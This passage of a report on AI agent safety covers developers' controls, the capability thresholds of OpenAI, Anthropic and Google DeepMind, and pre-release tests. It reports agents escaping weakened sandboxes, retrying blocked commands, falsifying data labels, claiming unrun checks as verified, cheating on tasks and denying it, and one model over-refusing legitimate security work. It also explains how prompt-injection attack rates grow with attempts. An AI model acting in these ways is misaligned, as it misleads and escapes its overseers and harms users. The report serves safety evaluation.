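Many of the fixes reduced the qualities that made the product an agent. Fifteen developers made the agent less adaptable, for example by setting some of its actions or responses in advance. Eight limited its tools or environment, seven required a person to confirm or revise its actions, and five gave it narrower or easier goals.

One developer's team wanted a more adaptable search, so it replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries, but the agent was less repeatable. At the time of the interview, the agent ran as a "predefined workflow". Another developer said of restricting an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

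The same could happen to the shop's coding agent. Its supplier might sell it as an agent that fixes bugs by itself, then require approval for each database change, and later remove the database connection. Each restriction makes sense after a near miss. But the shop could end up with a chatbot that only suggests fixes, and its engineers would still have to do the work the shop bought the agent to avoid.

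Some controls restrict the agent less. Fourteen developers had the agent's actions or results checked, often by another AI model, and 11 filtered the data going in or out. These controls can slow the agent down or raise its running costs, but they don't necessarily limit the tasks it can take on.

The figures come from one company and from what developers said about their own work. The share who worried about inaccuracy, 19 out of 35 (54%), can't be generalised to all agent developers. Lee and colleagues recruited people who had already dealt with agent risks, so the sample is probably more aware of those risks than most developers are. Three IBM employees coded the interviews, although colleagues from outside the company helped develop the themes. A developer who ranks a risk first in an interview may still ship the product without fixing it. The study is better evidence of how developers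 reason than of how common each concern is or how safe their products are.

### What each ranking misses

A ranking that starts with severity can neglect harm that is moderate but frequent. Suppose agents delete 2,000 business databases a year, at a cost of $50,000 each. That comes to $100 million a year. Now compare it with a catastrophe that would cost $500 billion:

- If its chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected damage is $500 million, and the catastrophe should come first.
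- If its chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is $50 million, and the deletions should come first.

These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. No developer can run enough tests to tell the two probabilities apart, so developers have to guess which risk should come first.

The comparison would not arise under OpenAI's framework, because a deleted database falls far short of severe harm. It would take four million deletions at $50,000 each to cause $200 billion of damage.

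OpenAI does work on everyday harm outside the framework. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection and whether the model obeys restrictions separately from its chapter on catastrophic risks. OpenAI also tests whether its models delete data unexpectedly. According to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, such incidents fell by about two-thirds from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.5, and users could recover the data about half the time. But the next version, GPT-5.6, was too willing to override users' restrictions and had a problem with lying, according to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. The framework sets no capability threshold for problems like these, so a bad result does not trigger the safeguards required for a tracked category.

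The best argument for putting severity first is that developers can't learn from a catastrophe and try again. They also have a commercial reason to fix ordinary failures, since a supplier whose agent keeps deleting databases will lose customers. Customers don't complain about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic adds that concentrating on a few risks produces more robust safeguards, which often partly carry over to other risks. Some safeguards carry over more than others. A monitor that looks for sabotage in an agent's actions might also catch a mistaken deletion, but a filter for questions about biological weapons won't.

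Putting business first can neglect people who never buy the product. Lee and colleagues compare their interviews with a survey by Kelley and colleagues (2023) of around 10,000 people in ten countries. Jobs and privacy were among the public's top concerns about AI, but the IBM developers did not treat either as central. Many worried about leaks of personal data, but partly because their clients did. The people whose data could leak may not be clients. In the shop's case, the agent's supplier answers to the shop and has no contract with the shop's customers.

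Product teams can also reasonably defend their ranking. They know their own users and tools, and they can fix the failures they see. A team that builds a customer support agent has little to contribute on biological weapons risks, so working on them would be a poor use of its time. Caring about business success also brings some outsiders' interests into the ranking. Eleven developers gave weight to regulation, and the prospect of a fine for leaking a stranger's address gives a developer a business reason to prevent the leak.

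The two rankings work reasonably well together when a laboratory handles catastrophes and a product team handles harm to its customers, but both can miss moderate harm to outsiders. Suppose a company's hiring agent wrongly rejects a few hundred qualified applicants. The harm is far too small for the laboratory's framework to cover. The applicants are not the supplier's customers, and the company, which is, may never find out about the mistake. Neither ranking would put that risk near the top unless a law made somebody pay for the harm.

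## How are capability thresholds set, and what do they trigger?

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must have specified safeguards in place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use thresholds for severe risks, where they can't wait for an accident to show that a model has become dangerous. Deciding early also guards against launch pressure, since developers can easily find reasons to skip expensive safeguards when customers are waiting for a release.

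### From a dangerous ability to a required safeguard

The method has four steps, shown here for cyberattacks:

1. Name the dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software.
2. Define a level of it. "Good at hacking" is too vague, because two experts could disagree about whether a model qualifies. "Can attack well-protected systems without human help" is better.
3. Choose tests that would reveal the ability, and decide beforehand which score counts as a warning.
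4. Fix the safeguards a model needs at that level, and the stage at which it needs them.

The third step is the weakest, because a test only approximates the ability. A model might pass a hacking test but fail against a real bank's network, or fail the test only because it refused to try. To avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, on its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out an ability.

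OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews a model's test results because a score alone doesn't settle whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can declare the threshold crossed, declare it not crossed, or ask for a deeper investigation. It also judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendation. Outside experts may advise the company but don't make the decision.

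The process also covers agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. A significant new feature can require a fresh assessment even when the underlying model hasn't changed.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has two levels for each ability it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. The table shows both levels for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement.

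| Level | What the model can do | Development | Internal deployment | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | High-standard security controls | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | Safeguards against misuse |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards | Only with those safeguards | Only with those safeguards |
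| Self-improvement, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | High-standard security controls | Nothing specific to this level | Nothing specific to this level |
| Self-improvement, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards | Only with those safeguards | Only with those safeguards |

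OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement triggers little by itself. The company treats it mainly as advance notice of the Critical threshold, which would require much larger investments in safety and security. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on those investments by the time a model reaches High.

The entries for Critical are incomplete, because they tell OpenAI to stop until it has worked out what to do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical. OpenAI said at the time that it had no models at that level and expected to update the framework before it had any.

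### How Astra became the first Critical model

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It based the conclusion on preliminary evidence from a few days of internal coding and hacking tests and from expert assessments. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

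OpenAI acted on the "cannot rule out" condition, which is much easier to meet than "has reached". The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted the networks and tools the model could reach, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. By 18 August, OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

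By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also built working attacks on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

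The expert assessments are the most relevant evidence because the definition of Critical is about real, well-protected systems. But the definition also requires "many" such systems and flaws "of all severity levels", and one browser and one operating system are too few to meet it. OpenAI either had more evidence than it published or leaned towards caution. Either way, experts had to judge whether a handful of impressive results met the definition.

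The classification required OpenAI to guard against malicious users and against Astra taking harmful actions by itself, both during development and after release. On a set of attempts to trick models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who tried ten different tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Refusals therefore can't be the only barrier, and OpenAI also uses software to screen requests and look for suspicious accounts.

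To test for the second danger, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also planned to restrict the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first and expand access for defenders later. It warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long agent runs unrelated to hacking.

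OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to judging the safeguards sufficient for release in 26 days. It designed Critical-level protections while some of Astra's development continued. To its credit, OpenAI paused work that fell short of the new security requirements and accepted real delays. But it decided what counted as sufficient only after it knew what it had built, which thresholds are supposed to prevent.

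### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic tried to specify more in advance. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place before a model needed them. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed this. The comparison below draws mainly on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI.

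| | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If the protections aren't ready | Pause development and deployment | No commitment to pause |
| Protections planned for | Two levels beyond current models | The next level only |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment at higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI research thresholds | One for automating an entry-level researcher's work, another for dramatic acceleration | One, for doubling the pace of AI progress |
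| Public reporting | Mainly on individual models | Also regular Risk Reports, and a roadmap of safety goals |

The old threshold for an entry-level researcher was already hard to apply. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue the wrong goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on sabotage risks anyway, and removed the threshold two weeks later.

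Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund report a second reason, that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so could mean very costly protections or a pause.

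They were initially rather negative about the rewrite. They mainly worried that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argued that a company that breaks a promise to pause would face a scandal, whereas a report that calls the risk too high and then justifies the release would not cause the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework".

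On balance, they came to accept the change because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old commitment also had an escape clause about competitors. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this doesn't oblige it to pause.

Critics are right that Anthropic weakened its commitments about future safeguards, but it did not lower the protections it already had. However, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's account on ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the software that screens conversations for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. As a result, it raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

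### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the levels most relevant to agents cover models that could speed up or automate AI research and development to a destabilising degree. When a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case before release. For advanced AI research levels, it also reviews one before large-scale internal deployment.

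A more exploratory set of levels deals with misalignment, covering models that can understand their own situation and evade oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they would undermine human control. OpenAI has no comparable threshold. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. It also applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level.

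### Has Anthropic crossed its AI research threshold?

Under version 3.4, a model can cross Anthropic's AI research threshold in two ways. It could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, which nobody in the dispute claims has happened. It could also cross the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically, meaning that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

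Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. This is different from doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August with a less confident private version. The published report put the research speed-up from AI at less than double. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measure, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97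 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The review was part of an 11-week investigation in which METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 staff interviews. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result, which is that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

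The 1.9 figure measures the whole acceleration in benchmark scores, whatever the cause, though it is often described as the amount by which AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

In November, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. In a filing for its stock market listing that month, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply to METR from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report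 on where the company stood in relation to its policy.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not seen the unredacted report.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. METR's findings easily meet the condition about the cause, since Anthropic requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration. The remaining question is whether an acceleration factor of 1.9 is close enough to 2 to meet the threshold.

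METR's estimate of 1.9 is below the threshold of 2, but its range is too wide to show that a model is on the safe side. If 1.9 is the middle of that range and the probabilities above it follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 40%. In the terms of Anthropic's example, the threshold is a yearly gain of 81 times, a rate of 1.9 would mean about 65 times, and METR's range would run from 27 to about 470. These figures are only a translation, because METR measured benchmark scores.

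The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares current progress with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended period it has seen without such help. If that period was 10% faster than the average METR used, the 1.9 figure falls to about 1.7. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions by arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too.

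OpenAI, by contrast, acted once it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical. If Anthropic applied the same rule, it would have to treat its own threshold as crossed, because neither METR's estimate nor Anthropic's private one rules that out. Anthropic's judgement is defensible as a best guess, but it leaves no margin for error.

Whether the threshold has been crossed matters less than it would have under Anthropic's old policy. Crossing it commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, better internal red-teaming, and Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. The policy does not require it to stop training or using the model. OpenAI's rule for Critical self-improvement does require a halt, but the trigger is a fivefold speed-up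 relative to 2024, so a laboratory could pass Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's.

### When the tests run out

A test saturates when models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. If a model fails at easy research tasks, the developer has good evidence that it can't automate a research team. If it succeeds at all of them, the developer no longer has that evidence, but the model may still be far below the threshold, because running a research programme is much harder than completing the tasks.

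According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" in its August report, but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. METR (2026) reviewed the earlier February assessment. It found the argument inadequately supported and considered the staff survey behind it weak evidence.

People who use the models know a lot about them, but their survey answers may not show how much AI speeds up research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR's estimate for the company's actual progress was 1.9 times. Staff may be exaggerating, or they may be doing 12 times as much of the work that wasn't holding research back. In either case, a developer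 can't tell from the survey figure where it stands relative to the threshold.

Measuring progress directly, as METR did, avoids relying on any single set of tasks, but it shows an acceleration only after it has begun. OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up in its own definition a "lagging indicator" for this reason, and pairs it with an earlier sign, a superhuman research agent, which is harder to define.

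That leaves expert judgement, which can take in evidence that no test captures, as it did with Astra. But most of the experts with full access work for the company. Anthropic was judging its threshold while preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason to play down the risk and a legal reason to disclose it.

A developer can make such judgements less likely to suit its own convenience by deciding beforehand what happens when experts are unsure. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" approach puts the burden of proof on whoever says the model is safe. Anthropic did something similar in late 2025, when it promised sabotage reports for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. The drawback is that some models will get safeguards they don't need.

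In September, OpenAI proposed going further by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Even if every test put the model below the threshold, a developer would have to argue that training was safe.

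## What is tested before an agent is released?

A developer needs evidence of how an agent behaves to argue that it is safe, and before release most of that evidence comes from tests. In a typical test, the developer puts the agent in a sandbox with some tools, gives it a task, records the trajectory and scores what happened.

### What the agent can do

Capability tests measure whether an agent can complete a task, including harmful ones. OSWorld 2.0 tests ordinary computer use. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

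ExploitGym tests how well agents can hack. Each task contains a target with a security flaw and a hidden text, the "flag", which the agent should only be able to read by breaking in. The agent passes if it produces the flag. According to thezvi, the November system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 reports 341 flags from 869 tasks, or 39%. Some of the tasks are impossible, so the model found more than 39% of the flags that could be found.

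A company can advertise a high score on OSWorld, whereas a high score on ExploitGym is a reason to add safeguards.

### Staying within what it was permitted

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature called Auto-review, which uses a second model to check certain commands and block unsafe ones. OpenAI tested what agents do after a command is blocked and they are told not to try anything similar. An agent passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it retries or gets around the check. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying. Astra never failed, and it could not have been trained on the test because OpenAI built the test after finishing Astra's training.

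Astra did worse in a similar test where the barrier was less explicit, such as an access-denied error or another warning from its environment. It looked for another way to do the same thing in 19% of runs, and Sol did so in 64%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but an agent that obeys a reviewer may still try to get around an error message.

The wording of an agent's permissions also affects its behavior. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules excluded it more explicitly. An online shop that wants its agent to leave the payment system alone should therefore say so explicitly. It should also withhold the password, because the more explicit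 rules didn't prevent every malicious action.

Anthropic ran a larger test of the same kind, with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The agent could solve most of them only by escaping. Anthropic counted the scenarios in which the agent used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox.

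| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

In most of these scenarios, the right behaviour is to fail the task. The 3.1% represents about 56 scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 took a forbidden route, usually when no permitted one existed. It doesn't show how often the model would leave a sandbox in normal work, where most tasks have a legitimate solution, or whether it could escape from a strong sandbox.

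The differences between models are more useful than the absolute rates. The fall from 39% to 3.1% took about five months and is far too large to be chance. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to be meaningful, since the margin of error with 1,800 scenarios is about 0.8 points either way. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to say it suspected a test, which makes its low figure harder to interpret.

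### Destructive actions

For Astra, OpenAI built simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The tasks are meant to cause accidents, with ambiguous instructions, similar file names and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI counted the runs that ended in an outcome the user had not wanted, with and without a "confirmation policy", which tells the agent when to stop and ask for approval.

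| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

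Written instructions more than halved the older model's overall rate but barely changed Astra's. They helped most with purchases, where the agent can easily recognise when to ask. They did little for Astra's data leaks, perhaps because an agent that has misunderstood who may see a file has no reason to check.

Destruction was the rarest of these outcomes, but it can be subtle. An agent told to undo its changes may also undo somebody else's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test in which, during long runs, agents shared workspaces with simulated users who were also making changes. The agent had to reverse its own work and leave theirs intact. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had trained on this skill, did much better than earlier models.

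### Truthful reports

A person who delegates a job to an agent often reads only the final message, so a false message can hide any of the failures above. To test for this, OpenAI gives the model a task that normally needs a web search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the final message fails to mention the problem. Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. On coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims, such as reporting a check that was never run, Sol's rate was four times Astra's. These ratios show improvement, but a customer can't work out from them how often to expect a false report.

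Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported how often two models falsified data labels in a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

These failures also occur outside tests designed to provoke them. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, described work as "verified end-to-end" without running it. Asking an agent afterwards does not reliably reveal such failures. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK institute caught all five models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit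 it when asked.

### Harmful requests

Refusal tests for chatbots score the model's written answer. OpenAI's version for agents also scores the model's actions, since an agent might write a refusal after sending a fraudulent email. The test uses difficult conversations modelled on real traffic, including some in which the model can act through connected services. OpenAI found that Astra recognised harmful requests and avoided harmful actions better than its predecessor.

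Developers need to test whether an agent helps with legitimate requests as well as whether it refuses malicious ones, because an agent that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score. Anthropic's June system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports results for both kinds of security request in its coding agent. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. This could hinder a company that uses the agent to find weaknesses in its own software.

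### Prompt injection, and why one attempt misleads

To test for prompt injection, a tester gives the agent a harmless task, hides an instruction in something it will read, and checks whether the agent obeys. The most widely used outside tests come from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public contests. The tests cover coding, computer use and other tools, and the hidden instructions are for harmful actions such as stealing data, destroying it or making payments.

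Results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The table compares these figures with two calculations.

| Attempts | Measured success | If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance | If 63% of situations were vulnerable and 37% immune |
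|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The third column uses the same calculation as the earlier example of ten tricks against Astra's refusals. All ten attacks fail with probability 0.953¹⁰, or 62%, so at least one works 38% of the time. After 100 attempts, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

The real attacker did worse than that because some situations are harder to attack than others. The model might be easier to fool through a web page than through an email, for example. After ten failed attacks, the attacker is probably facing a hard situation, so the next ten are less likely to work than the first ten were.

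The last column shows that a simple model can explain the gap. It assumes that each attack attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of situations and never works in the other 37%. The average for one attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%, and the predictions for 10 and 100 attempts almost exactly match the measurements. Other mixtures would fit too, since three numbers aren't enough to identify the right one. Attacks might also succeed in some of the seemingly immune situations if they were tried 1,000 times.

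A single-attempt figure misleads partly because attackers don't stop at one. Anyone who can submit one bug report to the shop can submit ten. But the figure also says surprisingly little about what happens when they do. Two models could both score 4.7% on one attempt:

- One always obeys the hidden instruction in 4.7% of situations and never in the rest. After 100 attempts, its figure is still 4.7%.
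- The other has the same 4.7% weakness everywhere. After 100 attempts, its figure is 99%.

The first model's developer can look for the situations where it is weak and fix them, while the second model's developer has a problem in every product. Single-attempt scores can even rank models in the wrong order. A model that fails 3% of the time in every situation looks better than Opus 4.5 on one attempt, but would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

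Attack success varies with the attacker as well as the situation. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for a November contest in which 4,508 people tried to break models' safeguards. They succeeded with 2.8% of 5.7 million messages. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have sent only a few messages, but the average across all attackers is still weak evidence of how often a skilled one would succeed.

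Newer models resist much better. For Astra's launch in September, Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests and estimated the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. It was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's December results, as reported by iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and, for Kimi, by Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, cover more developers:

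| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. Even at 2.3%, an attacker who made 15 attempts in each of 100 comparable situations should expect to succeed in two or three of them. The two models with the worst results in the table have weights that anyone can download. A company that hosts such a model has to add any further protection itself, so the model's own resistance matters more.

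Developers' own prompt-injection tests tend to produce better results than Gray Swan's. When OpenAI tested its models with its automated attacker, GPT-Red, the share of hidden instructions that succeeded fell 94%, from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. On Gray Swan's attacks, the drop was 69%. The two measures differ, but OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, which probably makes the internal test easier. OpenAI acknowledged a more direct overlap between training and testing in March, when it said that both prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.4 came from the same data as the model's training and did not show how it would handle new attacks.

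An agent can also resist manipulation by outsiders and still exceed the limits set for it. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. The same model went outside the weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios without an outsider tricking it into doing so.

### What makes agents hard to test

Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, so a developer can run a test once. An agent may pass a test one day and fail it the next, even though the developer has changed nothing. Huo and colleagues point out that the developer may then be unable to tell whether a defect, chance or something in the environment caused the failure.

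Developers repeat each test and must decide how to combine the runs. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will succeed at least once in five runs 99.97% of the time, but in all five only 33% of the time. One success is enough to cause concern when the test is for a dangerous ability, and one failure is enough when it is for a safety property. This is why a model passes OpenAI's hardest test of forbidden requests only if it resists every attempt in a series.

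Detecting rare failures takes many runs. Apollo ran the task 10,000 times and caught Astra falsifying labels in 0.17% of runs. A test of 100 runs, the number used for Sol, would have had an 84% chance of missing this behavior.

Judging success is also difficult. There may be a dozen good ways to fix the shop's tax bug, and an explanation that suits an engineer may be a poor one for an accountant. A grader therefore has to accept more than one good answer without being so loose that it passes bad work.

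An agent can also pass a test by looking up the answer. NIST, the US standards institute, reviewed test transcripts and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved three hacking tasks by using solutions published online. Agents can do the same on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, because it asks them to fix real bugs that programmers have since fixed, and the repaired code can be looked up. When an agent does this, its answer is correct, but its score no longer measures its ability to solve the problem.

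### How often do agents cheat on ordinary tasks?

Gray Swan's December tracker tests whether agents cheat to reach their goals. It covers 25 scenarios across 11 environments and runs each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, but it would have passed a test that checked only the free space.

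| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so, like a prompt-injection score, it can hide a concentrated weakness. A model that never cheats in 24 of the scenarios scores 4% if it always cheats in the remaining one, and 0.8% if it cheats there in one run out of five. A customer whose work resembles that scenario would see the model cheat much more often than the average.

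These percentages also can't be compared with Anthropic's sandbox figures, because Gray Swan's agents had ordinary tasks to do, while most of Anthropic's had tasks they could not complete legitimately. This is true even though 4.1% and 3.1% are close, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument for testing agents on chores, which is that small-scale cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. This argument is plausible, but 25 everyday scenarios can't confirm it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also makes them harder for outsiders to check. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it also runs private evaluations for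 AI laboratories.

### Who grades the test, and what counts as a pass?

The cheapest grader is a program that checks the final state, such as whether the agent produced the flag in a hacking test or whether the customer table still has all its rows. It gives consistent results and works for any outcome that leaves a clear trace. It can't determine whether a message was misleading, and it misses cases where the agent reached the right final state by unacceptable means, unless someone anticipated those means and wrote a check for them.

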